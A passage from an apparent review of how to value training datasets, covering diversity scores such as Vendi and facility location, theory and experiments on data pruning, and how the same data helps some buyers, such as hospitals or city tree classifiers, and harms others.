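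Earlier evidence for the Vendi score was strong. In *Prismatic Synthesis*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) applied it to gradients from a small language model and called the result G-Vendi. They had a large model write 1.5 million problems for each of two tasks, mathematics and judging whether one sentence follows from another. From these they drew 300 subsets of varying diversity, each containing 10,000 to 100,000 problems. They then fine-tuned an already trained model on each subset and tested it on benchmarks unlike the problems in the subset. Among subsets of equal size, the rank correlation between G-Vendi and performance was about 0.9 on both tasks.

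Diversity often mattered more than size in these tests, and training on 10,000 diverse problems often gave better results than training on 100,000 less diverse ones. When the test problems resembled the training data, size had the stronger effect, and the small diverse sets were less likely to give better results. Size can therefore be a more useful guide for a buyer when the test resembles the data for sale.

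Jung and colleagues also compared two mathematics datasets that were diverse in different ways. For the first, they gave the large model 10,000 example problems to imitate but only 100 personas, which are descriptions of imaginary people used to vary the topic and wording. For the second, they used 100 example problems and 10,000 personas. A model trained on 10,000 problems from the first dataset scored 54.8 on the unfamiliar benchmarks, while one trained on 50,000 from the second scored 42.1. G-Vendi ranked the datasets correctly. A Vendi score based on the meaning of the text ranked them in the wrong order at 10,000 problems, presumably because the second dataset covered more topics while repeating the same few kinds of reasoning.

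Bilmes and colleagues were able to build ImageNet subsets with Vendi scores close to the maximum, much higher than anyone had tested before. Greedy selection had required recomputing the eigenvalues for every candidate at every step, which was too slow for a pool as large as ImageNet. They found a way to update the old eigenvalues instead, which made selection about 35,000 times faster on average in their timing tests.

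Those subsets did badly. Accuracy rose with the Vendi score up to a point and then fell sharply, so the two were almost uncorrelated over the full range. When classes were exactly balanced, the initial rise disappeared and higher scores went with lower accuracy. When Bilmes and colleagues compared subsets of different sizes, the Vendi score sorted them almost entirely by size, so it had the same weakness as counting examples. Facility location still predicted accuracy across sizes.

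The two scores can rank subsets differently if we add a seventh picture, c, that has a similarity of 0 to all the others. The subset {a1, c} has a Vendi score of 2.00, slightly higher than the 1.99 of {a1, b1}. But its facility location score is only 4.1, compared with 5.6, because c matches only itself and the subset contains no match for the owls. The Vendi score depends only on how the selected examples differ from one another, so filling a subset with unusual pictures can raise it. Facility location also takes account of how well the selected examples represent the rest of the pool.

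Bilmes and colleagues suggest that *Prismatic Synthesis* found a positive correlation because its subsets all lay on the rising part of the curve. That is plausible, but they didn't repeat the language experiments on subsets with higher scores. The quality of the pools could also matter. Jung and colleagues generated all their problems by the same procedure to hold quality constant, whereas ImageNet contains mislabelled photographs, which a search for the most unusual examples is likely to collect. In a cleaner pool, the score might rise further before accuracy began to fall.

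Other tests give reasons to distrust the Vendi score. In *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026) computed it for nine sets of handwritten digits, using several measures of similarity. The set of thickened digits ranked last when the measure compared pixels and first when it compared the directions of edges. Classifiers trained on any of the nine sets were nearly perfect, so this experiment gives little evidence about whether the score predicts accuracy. On chest X-rays, where performance varied more, the rank correlation between Vendi scores and performance was 0.4 or less, though there were only five datasets.

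Ba, Abolhasani and Pan (2025), in *Predict Training Data Quality via Its Geometry in Metric Space*, fine-tuned a language model on sets of 500 texts chosen from the centre of a collection, from its edges or at random. Average accuracy was 84.5% for the random sets, 83.6% for the central sets and 83.2% for the edge sets, which had the highest Vendi scores. These gaps are about as large as the variation between runs, so the method of choosing the texts made little difference to accuracy. The model had already learned a great deal of language before fine-tuning, which may have reduced the effect of the selection.

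The ImageNet comparison was slightly unfair to the Vendi score. Bilmes and colleagues gave both scores the same gradients, but they converted these into similarities with a more flexible formula for facility location, because their fast method for the Vendi score works only with a simpler one. They tested the effect of this on a small collection of Airbnb photographs by choosing 356 pictures to show as many of 356 different rooms as possible. Maximising the Vendi score covered 245 rooms with the simple formula and 274 with the flexible one, while facility location covered 317. The choice of formula therefore explains about 40% of the gap in this test.

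### What the poor subsets contain

Bilmes and colleagues print the photographs from three categories in two balanced 5% subsets, one good and one poor. In the good subset, the accordions are large, central and easy to recognise. In the poor one, an accordion may be barely visible among other instruments, and one picture shows a whole band. The poor subset's maracas category includes a picture of a pair of mallets with no maracas, and its stretcher category includes a wheelchair. They chose these three categories from thirty because the differences were easy to see, so the differences in most of the other categories are probably less striking.

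The reversed procedure collects such pictures because they resemble little else in the pool and therefore add little to the score. In a subset full of them, some of the labels are wrong, and many of the correctly labelled pictures are poor examples of a typical accordion. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two faults. If wrong labels caused most of the loss in accuracy, the result would mainly confirm that labelling errors are harmful, and a seller could fix the problem by checking the labels. Bilmes and colleagues don't report how many labels were wrong in each subset, or train on a version with the errors corrected.

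The large subsets that lost to smaller ones had been deliberately built to be poor. Bilmes and colleagues consider balanced random sampling suboptimal because their high-scoring subsets did better, but they don't claim that a well-chosen 5% of ImageNet beats a random 20%. A buyer could easily mistake the headline result for that much stronger finding. The poor subsets are also unlike what most sellers would offer, since few would assemble 240,000 photographs by looking for the least representative ones.

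Even so, size does not determine value. The poor subsets consist of real ImageNet photographs with the standard labels that researchers have trained on for years, and measuring value by size would rate them the same as any other subsets of equal size.

### How far to trust the score

The correlations of 0.917 and 0.930 probably overstate how well facility location would predict accuracy in ordinary use. A large share of the subsets were chosen to maximise or minimise the facility location score, which widened the range of scores, and correlations tend to be higher over a wide range. For example, height would predict weight unusually well in a group made up mostly of very tall and very short people. The random subsets have almost the same score and almost the same accuracy, so there is little difference for any score to predict. A buyer's real choices may well vary more than the random subsets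 but less than the ones chosen for extreme scores.

The test photographs played no part in selecting the subsets, so the selection method doesn't cast doubt on the differences in accuracy. Bilmes and colleagues also tested facility location on subsets they had built by maximising other scores. They repeated the comparison on the Airbnb photographs and on a collection of newsgroup posts, and found correlations of at least 0.949. But they trained no model on those datasets, so the evidence about accuracy comes from ImageNet alone. They instead measured how many rooms or newsgroups a subset covered, and a score designed to measure coverage should do well on that test.

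The result also comes from one small network with one set of training settings. A larger model might make better use of unusual photographs, and a subset of clear, typical pictures may need different settings from a subset of confusing ones. The ranking was stable across budgets, so the result is less likely to be an accident of one training length, but a different network might still rank the subsets differently.

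Facility location can go wrong in small collections. In the pool of seven photographs, once a subset contains a1 and b1, the next choice that raises the score most is the odd picture c, which adds 1 by matching itself, while another accordion adds only 0.1. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set*, identify this as a flaw in methods that choose examples during training. Noisy examples score too highly because each one matches itself perfectly and the batch contains few others to outweigh that. They fine-tuned language models by taking 128 examples at each step and keeping 64. With one model, a method based on facility location averaged 53.4% over four tasks, barely more than the 52.6% from choosing at random and less than the 54.2% from using all 128.

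In a pool of a million photographs, a typical photograph of an accordion can improve the match for hundreds of others, so the credit it gets for matching itself matters much less. That may be why the same score did well on ImageNet and poorly in small batches. Moser and colleagues nevertheless argue that coverage isn't enough even for larger selections, and a subset should also draw on the crowded parts of the pool. They multiply each candidate's similarities by a weight that peaks for examples in neighbourhoods of average density, so outliers and examples from very crowded areas count for less. Some other theories of which examples to keep favour difficult examples over typical ones.

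The greatest practical obstacle is the number of comparisons. Facility location requires the similarity between every pair of examples, and ImageNet has more than a trillion pairs. Bilmes and colleagues reduced the work by keeping only the highest similarities for each photograph, about 2,000 of them. A pool ten times as large would have a hundred times as many pairs, and they accept that the method won't scale to extremely large datasets. The score also depends on the pool. Someone choosing between two sellers would first have to assemble a collection that represents what the model needs to learn, and then get access to both datasets to compare them with it, whereas counting examples requires neither step.

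## How discarding examples can lower test error

Bilmes and colleagues found small ImageNet subsets that produced better models than larger subsets of different photographs. Training on part of a dataset can also produce a better model than training on all of it. The second case is harder to reconcile with measuring value by size, because under the usual scaling laws adding examples never makes a dataset worse. Researchers who study data pruning, the removal of examples according to a score or rule, try to explain when less data is better and which examples to remove.

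### A selected part that outperformed the whole

In *Are all training examples equally valuable?* (2013), Lapedriza, Bylinskii and colleagues trained object detectors to find things such as buses and birds in photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection with 20 kinds of object. They scored each example by training a detector with it as the only example of its kind, alongside all the pictures of other things, and measuring how well the detector found objects of that kind across the training set. Clear, complete, typical views scored well, while objects that were partly hidden or cut off scored badly.

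This score doesn't account for repetition among the examples, so they also built subsets greedily. They divided the examples into batches and repeatedly added the batch that most improved the detector's performance on the training set. The best subset included only three examples from a group of 30 very similar geese.

With a very simple classifier, linear discriminant analysis, a subset of the training examples beat the full set for each of the 20 kinds of object, and the best subset always contained less than half of the examples. With a more robust classifier, a support vector machine, a subset beat the full set for 16 of the 20, and the best subsets always contained more than half of the examples. Lapedriza and colleagues conclude that more complex models are less easily harmed by bad examples.

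They seem to have chosen the size of each best subset using the test results, which would exaggerate the gains a little. But when they tested the detectors on photographs from a different collection, average performance peaked at the same subset, so the gains were probably not just luck.

A detector trained only on the lowest-ranked examples still did better than chance, and it improved as more of them were added. Having more data to choose from also helped. When Lapedriza and colleagues chose from a random quarter or half of the original data, their best subsets did worse than those chosen from all of it.

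### Hard examples, easy examples and the amount of data

*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) develops a mathematical theory of pruning for the perceptron, one of the simplest classifiers. A perceptron multiplies each of *N* input numbers by a weight, adds the results and outputs yes if the total is positive. Its weights define a flat boundary between the yes and no inputs. In the theory, a "teacher" perceptron labels *P* random inputs, and a "student" perceptron is trained to recover the teacher's weights from these examples. The student's test error is the angle between the two sets of weights, divided by 180 degrees. The ratio α = *P*/*N* measures how plentiful the data are.

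An example's margin is its distance from the boundary, counted as negative if it is on the wrong side. Examples with large margins are easy and those with small margins are hard. Pruning has four steps:

1. Train a "probe" student briefly on all the data.
2. Compute each example's margin from the probe's boundary.
3. Keep the fraction *f* of examples with the smallest margins.
4. Train a new student from scratch on what is left.

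A two-dimensional case shows why hard examples can be valuable. Suppose the inputs are 1,000 random points on a circle and the teacher's boundary is a line through the centre. A student can rotate its own line in either direction only until it reaches a point that it would then mislabel. Just two points set these limits, which are about a third of a degree apart on average. Discarding the other 998 would not reduce precision.

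With thousands of dimensions and few examples, however, the student hasn't learned even roughly which way the boundary faces. An easy example lies far from the boundary, so its position and label together reveal much more about the teacher's direction than those of a hard example, which lies almost along the boundary. A student trained on only a few hard examples therefore does worse than one trained on the same number of random examples.

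The resulting rule is to keep the hard examples when data are plentiful and the easy ones when data are scarce. For amounts in between, Sorscher and colleagues calculate that keeping examples of intermediate difficulty works best. They found the same switch between easy and hard examples when they trained a ResNet-18 on pruned subsets of CIFAR-10. They suggest that earlier researchers missed it because they had always started from large datasets.

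Later work supports the rule, with some exceptions. *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning* (2025) reports that choosing difficult examples also works well for language tasks when the data budget is large. Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon (2023), in *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision*, confirm that easier examples are better in some high-dimensional problems. They also find cases where favouring hard examples helps but taking only the very hardest fails badly.

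### How a good ranking could beat a power law

With random examples, the student's error in this theory is proportional to 1/α, so halving it takes twice as much data. If a developer always keeps the same fraction of the pool, choosing the hardest examples, the error falls quickly at first but then returns to the same power law. To do better in the long run, the developer has to keep a smaller fraction as the pool grows. The error then falls at least exponentially with the number of examples kept, so each additional batch of a given size cuts it by at least the same percentage.

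Random examples become less informative as the student learns because most of them lie far from the part of the boundary that is still uncertain. With increasingly strict pruning, each new example still adds useful information, in an amount that approaches one nat (about 1.4 bits).

In the exponential law, dataset size includes only the examples kept after pruning. On the circle, two points fix the line to a third of a degree only because they were chosen as the best of 1,000. Halving the uncertainty would require a pool of 2,000. Pruning can save a lot of training for someone who already has a huge pool, but it is much less useful for someone who must pay for every example in it.

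These results assume that the probe has found the teacher's boundary exactly. If the probe's boundary is off, the examples closest to it may not be close to the teacher's. Sorscher and colleagues calculate that when the two boundaries differ by an angle of 10 degrees, there is eventually no benefit in keeping less than 24% of the data. At 20 degrees the limit is 46%. Beyond that point the power law returns. They found a similar effect with SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Test error stayed above a power law when they ranked the examples with a probe trained for only 4 epochs, but fell below it with a probe trained for 40.

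The theory also assumes random inputs, a linear boundary and correct labels. Datasets of real photographs meet none of these conditions exactly, so the evidence for pruning them has to come from experiments.

### Tests on photographs

Sorscher and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet, varying the size of the starting set and the fraction kept. In all three, keeping only hard examples helped when the starting set was large and hurt when it was small. When they pruned larger sets more heavily, the error fell faster than the power law for random data predicts. They trained 300 more models on SVHN to examine the curve more closely, and an exponential fitted it much better than a power law.

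Models already trained on other data needed even fewer examples. A vision transformer, another kind of image network, was first trained on a larger version of ImageNet. Fine-tuning it on a selected 10% of CIFAR-10 then worked at least as well as fine-tuning it on the whole dataset.

They then compared ten pruning scores on ImageNet, using a ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18. The table shows top-5 accuracy (the percentage of photographs for which the model's five best guesses included the right answer) for random selection and five of the ten scores. Without pruning, the model scored 90.8%.

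| Score | Examples it favours | 90% kept | 80% kept | 70% kept | 60% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 89.8 | 89.9 | 89.1 | 88.2 |
| Memorisation | Those that models get wrong unless they have trained on them | 90.2 | 90.7 | 89.8 | 89.0 |
| Active learning | Those that a group of models is unsure about | 90.4 | 90.3 | 89.3 | 89.4 |
| EL2N, one model | Those with large errors early in training | 90.5 | 90.3 | 89.8 | 88.5 |
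| Self-supervised prototypes | Those unlike the typical member of their cluster | 90.2 | 90.5 | 89.5 | 88.5 |
| Influence, maximum | Those that most help with some test photograph | 90.6 | 89.8 | 88.7 | 88.1 |

No pruned set beat the full one. Memorisation came closest. Using it to discard 20% of the photographs lowered accuracy by only about 0.2 points, compared with 1.0 point for discarding a random 20%. Repeated runs of the same model can differ by half a point either way, so many of the differences in the table could be due to chance. With 60% of the photographs kept, the best of the ten scoring methods did 1.2 points better than random selection, and two did slightly worse. Sorscher and colleagues think ImageNet may be unusually hard to prune because its creators had already filtered out uninformative pictures.

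Every model trained for the same number of epochs, so a model trained on 60% of the data took 60% as many steps. This puts the pruned sets at a disadvantage against the full set, but doesn't affect comparisons within a column. When Sorscher and colleagues gave extra steps to a model trained on 80% of the data, its accuracy rose from 90.2% to about 90.5%.

All the scores also tended to remove far more photographs from some categories than from others, which lowered accuracy. To correct this, Sorscher and colleagues had to keep at least half as many photographs in each category as equal pruning would have left. Part of the success in the table therefore comes from this correction and not from the scores.

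The prototype score attracted interest because it needs no labels. It groups photographs by similarity and treats those far from the centre of their group as hard. However, *Coreset Selection via LLM-based Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) cites results for unlabelled training sets in which random subsets did better than those chosen with this score.

### Why pruning by score fails when little is kept

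Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, argue that this whole family of methods breaks down when developers keep about 30% of the data or less. Their argument covers any method that gives each example its own score and keeps those with the best scores:

1. In a very large pool, keeping the best-scoring 20% amounts to setting a cut-off. The method keeps every example on one side of it and discards every example on the other.
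2. The kept examples therefore come from only part of the original distribution. A larger pool supplies more examples from that part and none from the rest.
3. Training finds the model that best fits the kept part.
4. If that model differs from the one that best fits the whole distribution, the resulting extra error never disappears, however large the pool.

Random selection avoids this problem because a large random sample resembles its pool, so the model that fits the sample best will also be nearly the best fit for the pool.

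When labels are noisy, keeping only the highest-scoring examples can distort the proportions of the labels. Suppose that inputs in some region are labelled "yes" 90% of the time and "no" otherwise, so 1,000 examples include about 900 "yes" and 100 "no". GraNd, a score closely related to EL2N, is higher for examples that would change the model more. Even a scoring model that predicts these probabilities perfectly has an error of 0.9 on each "no" example and only 0.1 on each "yes" example. A strict cut-off therefore keeps the 100 "no" examples and discards the rest, and a new model trained on the remaining data learns that the answer in this region is always "no".

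Ayed and Hayou ran this kind of experiment with a million examples. When they kept 20%, the labels on the two sides of the boundary had swapped. More lenient pruning also kept examples close to the boundary, where both labels are common. These examples were useful, and they are the first to disappear as the cut-off becomes stricter.

Ayed and Hayou prove two main results about when the extra error persists. If a score uses the labels, and both labels can occur for the same input, then pruning fails for any sufficiently flexible model once the fraction kept is small enough. A score that ignores the labels may still work on some data, but they can construct a distribution on which it fails by putting most of the data where the score is poor. The 30% figure comes from experiments rather than the proofs, and the true threshold depends on the data, the score and the model.

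In their own tests on CIFAR-10 and the similar but finer-grained CIFAR-100, three scores generally did worse than random selection when less than 30% of the data remained. One of them, DeepFool, came close to random selection when they applied it after one epoch of training. Inane, Haghifam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Data Selection*, also found random selection hard to beat on these datasets. They then swapped examples in a subset chosen by EL2N to bring its average gradient closer to that of the full data. This raised accuracy by 2.6 points, as one would expect if the original subset was unrepresentative.

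Sorscher and colleagues have another explanation for such failures. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so keeping 10% leaves 5,000, and their theory predicts that hard examples are a poor choice when data are scarce. A larger pool will solve the problem if scarcity causes it, but not if the cause is a distorted distribution.

Ayed and Hayou's synthetic experiments, with pools of up to a million examples, come closest to testing this. GraNd beat the power law when a straight boundary separated the classes and every label was correct. When the boundary was more complicated or the labels were noisy, it did badly if only a small fraction of the examples was kept, even with plenty of data. Each theory therefore seems to hold for the kind of data it describes. Ayed and Hayou assume a fixed model and an ever-growing pool, while Sorscher and colleagues let the number of weights grow with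 the data and assume that labels are never wrong. Ayed and Hayou acknowledge that their proofs don't cover models that grow with the data, which are common in practice.

As a remedy, they also suggest reserving part of the kept set for random examples from the discarded region and giving these more weight in training. If a developer keeps 20% of the pool and chooses a tenth of that at random, each random example has to count about 41 times as much as a selected one. The extra error then vanishes as the pool grows. In their simplest experiment, the corrected method needed a half to a third as much data as random selection when a moderate fraction of the pool was kept, but it still did worse than random selection when only 10% was kept. On photographs it could beat random selection if the proportion of random examples was right, but the advantage was not always significant and the right proportion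 was hard to find.

The objection applies to ranking examples one at a time, and methods that consider the subset as a whole can do better. *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates* (2022) compares several leading scores on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Most matched or beat random selection when at least half of the data was kept, but did worse than random when only 10% or 20% was kept. With 10% kept, a method designed to cover the whole distribution beat random selection by about 7 points on CIFAR-10 and 5 on ImageNet. Facility location, the score that Bilmes and colleagues used, also rewards coverage.

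### When the labels themselves are unreliable

*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) extends the theory to training data with systematically wrong labels, such as those written by another model. It uses three directions, each defining a flat boundary. The truth, *w*\*, determines the labels of the test examples, the generator, *w_g*, determines the labels of the training examples, and the pruner, *w_o*, determines which training examples are kept. The quality of the labels is measured by ρ, the cosine of the angle between the generator and the truth, and the quality of the pruner by ρ\*, the cosine of the angle between the pruner and the truth. A generator that is 18 degrees from the truth, for example, mislabels 18/180, or 10%, of the examples.

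Their main theorem gives the exact test error of a linear classifier trained on the pruned data, when the number of examples and the number of input dimensions are both very large and in a fixed ratio:

test error = (1/π) arccos(|m₀| / √ν₀)

Here *m*₀ measures how far the trained classifier points in the true direction and √ν₀ measures its overall length, so their ratio is the cosine of the angle between classifier and truth. Both depend on the amount of data and on the three directions. The pruning rule affects them through only four numbers. If *G* is an example's position relative to the pruner's boundary, and *q*(*G*) is 1 for examples that the rule keeps and 0 for the rest, two of these numbers are

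p = E[q(G)] and γ = E[q(G)G²]

Of the four numbers that describe a pruning rule, *p* is the fraction of examples kept, and γ reflects how far the kept examples lie from the boundary. The other two measure how strongly the labels of the kept examples align with the pruner's direction and with the generator's. Two pruning rules with the same four numbers lead to the same error, even if they keep different examples.

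The same formula, with different values for the four numbers, applies to a pruner that also rejects examples whose labels differ from its own predictions. In 15 simulated settings, the predicted errors differed from the measured ones by 1.8% on average and always by less than 5%.

A second theorem identifies the best rule for keeping a given fraction of the examples when data are abundant and the pruner is nearly perfect. The best rule keeps the hardest examples if the generator is also nearly perfect, and the easiest if the generator is poor.

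A generator's errors are concentrated near the true boundary. Suppose again that the generator is 18 degrees off. The label of an example on the true boundary is then no better than a coin toss. Half a standard deviation away, about 6% of the labels are wrong, and one standard deviation away, only about 0.1% are. Keeping only the easiest examples therefore removes most of the errors, even though the pruner doesn't use the labels.

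Sorscher and colleagues recommend keeping easy examples when data are scarce, but unreliable labels can be a reason to keep them even when data are plentiful.

Dohmatob and colleagues also compared keeping hard examples with keeping random ones across four combinations of dataset size (small or large) and generator quality (good or poor). Using all the data gave the lowest error in three of the four. Heavy pruning beat the full set only when the dataset was large and the generator was good. Keeping all the data should therefore be the default unless there is good evidence that the pool is large and its labels are sound.

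The gain in that fourth case probably depends on how the classifier learns. Dohmatob and colleagues fit it by least squares, so examples far from the boundary can influence the result even when the classifier already gets them right. The student perceptron in Sorscher and colleagues' theory depends mainly on the examples closest to its boundary, so leaving easy examples in would do little harm.

In a test of the predictions on ImageNet, a vision transformer trained on the dataset's photographs both labelled data and chose which examples to keep. Keeping easy examples worked better when the transformer had been trained on 160,000 photographs, while keeping hard examples worked better when it had been trained on all 1.2 million. This fits the theory, but the amount of data and the quality of the labels rose together, so the experiment can't show which of them caused the switch.

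In another test, Dohmatob and colleagues retrained a model repeatedly on its own labels. Its accuracy declined over several rounds when they used every example, but held steady when they kept only hard examples with valid labels. Checking the labels removes the main reason to avoid hard examples when the labeller is imperfect. They also use the theory to explain the success of small reasoning datasets such as s1, but rely on other researchers' results for this.

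The theory covers linear classifiers with normally distributed inputs, and Dohmatob and colleagues list non-linear models as future work. The theorem on the best rule also assumes an almost perfect pruner, which could itself be used as the classifier unless it took too much compute to run or was available only for filtering. With a poor pruner, the examples that look easy may not have reliable labels.

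### Finding the examples to discard

Discarding examples most clearly improves on using the full dataset when the labels are poor. Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag (2022), in *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision*, studied training sets labelled by rough automatic rules instead of people. Keeping only the examples whose labels seemed most trustworthy raised accuracy by up to 19 percentage points. *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning* (2026) analyses a simpler approach, in which a developer trains a model on all the data, discards the examples the model gets wrong and trains again on the rest. This can reduce the harm from wrong labels even though the filtering model learned from them.

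Pruning can also help when the labels are good. Kolossov and colleagues started with about 34,000 images, used one model's predictions to choose which to keep, and trained a simple classifier on the features of those images. With good selection, keeping only about 40% of the images gave an error close to that of training on the full set, and in some cases lower. The model used for selection worked about as well when trained on 1,472 separate images as when trained on ten times as many.

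They explain that uncertain examples can determine a model's parameters more precisely than typical ones. Training on the uncertain examples alone then gives a more precise estimate than training on all the data, because the typical examples dilute their effect. But this works only if the same parameters suit both kinds of example. This condition fails in the cases Ayed and Hayou describe.

Even when a good subset exists, a developer may not be able to identify it. Inane and colleagues prove this for a family of artificial problems with many rare types of example, only some of which matter in the test. Someone who knew which types mattered could keep less than a third of the data and still have almost no error. A developer who has only the training data and a validation set (further examples for comparing candidate subsets) can't tell which examples to keep, and the resulting error disappears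 only if the validation set is much larger than the training set.

The theorem holds even with unlimited computing power, but it describes only the worst case. The minimum error it guarantees is never more than about 0.002%, although the actual error could be much larger. The theorem rules out a method that always finds the best subset, but not methods that usually find a good one. To find out whether a particular method has found a good subset, a developer still has to train on that subset and compare the result with training on a random subset of the same size.

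## The case for relative value: the same data are worth different amounts to different users

Pruning scores and filters reflect which examples a dataset contains but, like a count, they don't reflect how its value differs between users. The same dataset can greatly improve one developer's model and make another's worse, so anyone reporting its value has to specify which developer it applies to.

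### What the buyer already holds

Suppose a buyer holds a dataset *B* and a seller offers a dataset *A*. The conditional value of *A* is the difference it makes to what the buyer has:

f(A | B) = f(A ∪ B) − f(B)

Here *f* is the value of a training set. For the pool of accordions and owls, we can use the facility location score as a proxy for *f*. The table shows how much each of four buyers would gain from a2, an accordion, and from b2, an owl.

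| Buyer already holds | Gain from a2 | Gain from b2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| a1 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| b1 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| a1 and b1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A buyer with one accordion gains 25 times as much from the owl as from a second accordion, and the reverse is true for a buyer with one owl. No fixed pair of scores for the accordion (a2) and the owl (b2) can therefore guide both buyers. A higher score for a2 would lead the first buyer to the wrong choice, a higher score for b2 would mislead the second, and equal scores would help neither. The same problem affects any fixed score, whether it measures quality or counts examples.

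Under the usual scaling law, the gain from a dataset also varies between buyers, but the larger of two datasets adds more for every buyer. With conditional value, the smaller one can add more for some buyers.

Real data can harm a model, a possibility the example leaves out. The facility location score never falls when a set grows, so the worst purchase in this pool only wastes money.

### Hospitals that gain or lose from the same records

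Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, trained models to predict which intensive-care patients would die, with 1,500 records for training and 400 for testing from each of 12 American hospitals. They measured AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

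With a simple classifier, adding hospital 443's records to hospital 243's raised the AUC for hospital 243's patients by 0.08. Adding them to hospital 420's records lowered the AUC for hospital 420's patients by 0.01. The drop might be chance, because death rates at most of the hospitals were about 5% to 10%, which means a test set of 400 patients usually includes only 20 to 40 deaths. The contrast between a large gain and no gain is more convincing than the drop itself.

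For hospital 199, Shen and colleagues compared three ways of enlarging the training set by the same amount. The AUC was 0.842 with the hospital's own data alone. It rose to 0.855 with data from the three most similar hospitals, stayed at 0.842 with a mixture from all the hospitals, and fell to 0.826 with data from the three least similar. To measure similarity, they trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart, and treated the hospitals as more similar the harder this was. Comparing patients' age, sex and race was not a reliable guide.

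In the toy example, buyers gain most from data least like their own, but the hospitals did best with partners that resembled them, because the two have different targets. A buyer's photographs have to represent a pool of accordions and owls, so a buyer with only one kind lacks half of what it needs. Each hospital wants predictions for its own patients, whom its own records already represent. Adding records of very different patients makes the training set less like the test set, which can harm predictions more than the extra examples improve them.

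In *Dataset-to-Dataset Evaluation Before (and Without) Sharing Data*, Fuentes, Xu and Chen (2025) repeated the experiment with the same 12 hospitals. Each hospital had 1,500 records of its own and added 1,500 from a partner. For 10 of the 12, at least one possible partner made the predictions worse. Each hospital had eleven possible partners, so chance alone could produce a small drop with one of them, but the result still shows that doubling a small dataset does not guarantee improvement. In a second experiment, they predicted whether people in 15 American states earned more than $50,000 a year, and for 10 of the states, adding another state's data could make the predictions worse.

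Part of a dataset's value may still be common to all buyers. The three hospitals most similar to hospital 199 were also the three most similar to hospital 443, and two hospitals were among the three least similar to both. One of those two, hospital 73, had a death rate of only 1.9%, so 1,500 of its records would include fewer than 30 deaths for a model to learn from. Replacing a hospital's own training records with those of hospital 199 raised AUC by 0.06 at hospital 73 but lowered it by 0.04 at hospital 338.

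The same purchase can also look good or bad depending on how the buyer measures success. When hospital 199 added data from the three most similar hospitals, its AUC rose, but accuracy for the patient group with the worst predictions fell from 75% to 50%. At hospital 443, the same strategy raised worst-group accuracy from 58% to 83%. Some groups were very small, and Shen and colleagues think this probably explains the fall at hospital 199.

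*When More is Less* (2023) tests more directly how adding data affects the worst-off group. Adding a second hospital's data lowered accuracy for that group in 43% of cases, even though the added data came from the hospital that supplied the test patients. The paper's proposed explanation is that combining sources creates misleading correlations. For instance, if most cases of a disease come from one of two hospitals, a model can do well in training by recognising the hospital instead of the disease.

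### What the model is for

The hospitals differed in both the data they held and the patients they wanted to treat. In *DataS3*, Hulkund, Maalouf and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the target by giving every user the same pool of data. Their benchmark has five image collections, each with four "deployments", which are places or settings where someone wants to use a model. One collection contains street-level photographs of trees in US and Canadian cities, and the task is to name each tree's genus. For each of four cities, Hulkund and colleagues trained one model on the whole pool of 781,000 photographs and another on a subset from that city or from others in the region.

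| City where the model is used | Source of the subset | Photographs in the subset | Accuracy with the subset | Accuracy with the whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrey | Surrey | 70,000 | 86% | 35% |
| Calgary | Calgary | 123,000 | 86% | 48% |
| Los Angeles | San Francisco, San Jose | 35,000 | 38% | 16% |
| Washington, DC | Charlottesville, Pittsburgh, New York | 26,000 | 39% | 14% |

The four subsets have no photographs in common, so if someone rated every photograph in the pool for quality and kept the best tenth, the result could not match all four.

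Much of the harm in Surrey came from photographs of trees that don't grow there. Removing only the genera absent from the city left 368,000 photographs and raised accuracy from 35% to 67%. Training on the 70,000 local photographs still gave much better results, perhaps because trees of the same genus look different in other cities, or because the local photographs have the right proportions of each genus. In Los Angeles, removing the absent genera made no difference.

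In 19 of the 20 deployments, at least one of the subsets that Hulkund and colleagues tried beat the whole pool. A few of these wins may be luck, because some were by a single percentage point and Hulkund and colleagues report each method's best result over several settings. The exception was a model that steers a car in Holland Village, a district of Singapore. Training on the whole pool gave less than half the error of training on 4,600 local images, which suggests that a well-matched dataset can be too small.

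Finding the right subset required knowing where the images came from. Hulkund and colleagues also tested automatic methods that had only a small, unlabelled sample of images from the deployment, and these often did worse than training on everything. A seller who records the place and date of each photograph therefore helps buyers find the part they need, without changing the size of the dataset.

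Specific targets matter less to developers of general-purpose models, who want good results everywhere. Two such developers with similar data and tests might value a new dataset almost equally. The case for relative value is strongest when buyers have narrow and different needs.

### How much training the buyer can afford

Two buyers with the same target and no data of their own may still rank two datasets differently if one can do more training than the other. Goyal, Maini and colleagues demonstrated this in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), using a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs from DataComp. They trained small CLIP models for 32 million to 640 million samples seen, far fewer than for the large public CLIP models.

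One popular filter keeps the pairs whose caption best matches the image, about 10% of this pool. When models trained on 128 million samples, counting repeats, the filtered data beat the unfiltered pool by 7.5 percentage points, averaged over 18 tests. Beyond about 450 million samples, the unfiltered pool did better. By then a model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times, but each unfiltered pair only three or four times. A buyer who chose the larger set would therefore get the worse data for training on 128 million samples, but the better data for training on more than about 450 million.

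To explain the reversal, Goyal and colleagues start from a familiar kind of scaling law:

y = a·n^b + d

Here *y* is the model's error, *n* is the number of samples seen, and *d* is the error that training cannot remove. The exponent *b* is negative, and the more negative it is, the faster the error falls. Goyal and colleagues treat *b* as the utility of the data. They ranked the image-caption pairs with a filter that hides any writing in the image before comparing it with the caption. They then divided the top 40% of the pool into four buckets of about 12.8 million pairs and trained models on each.

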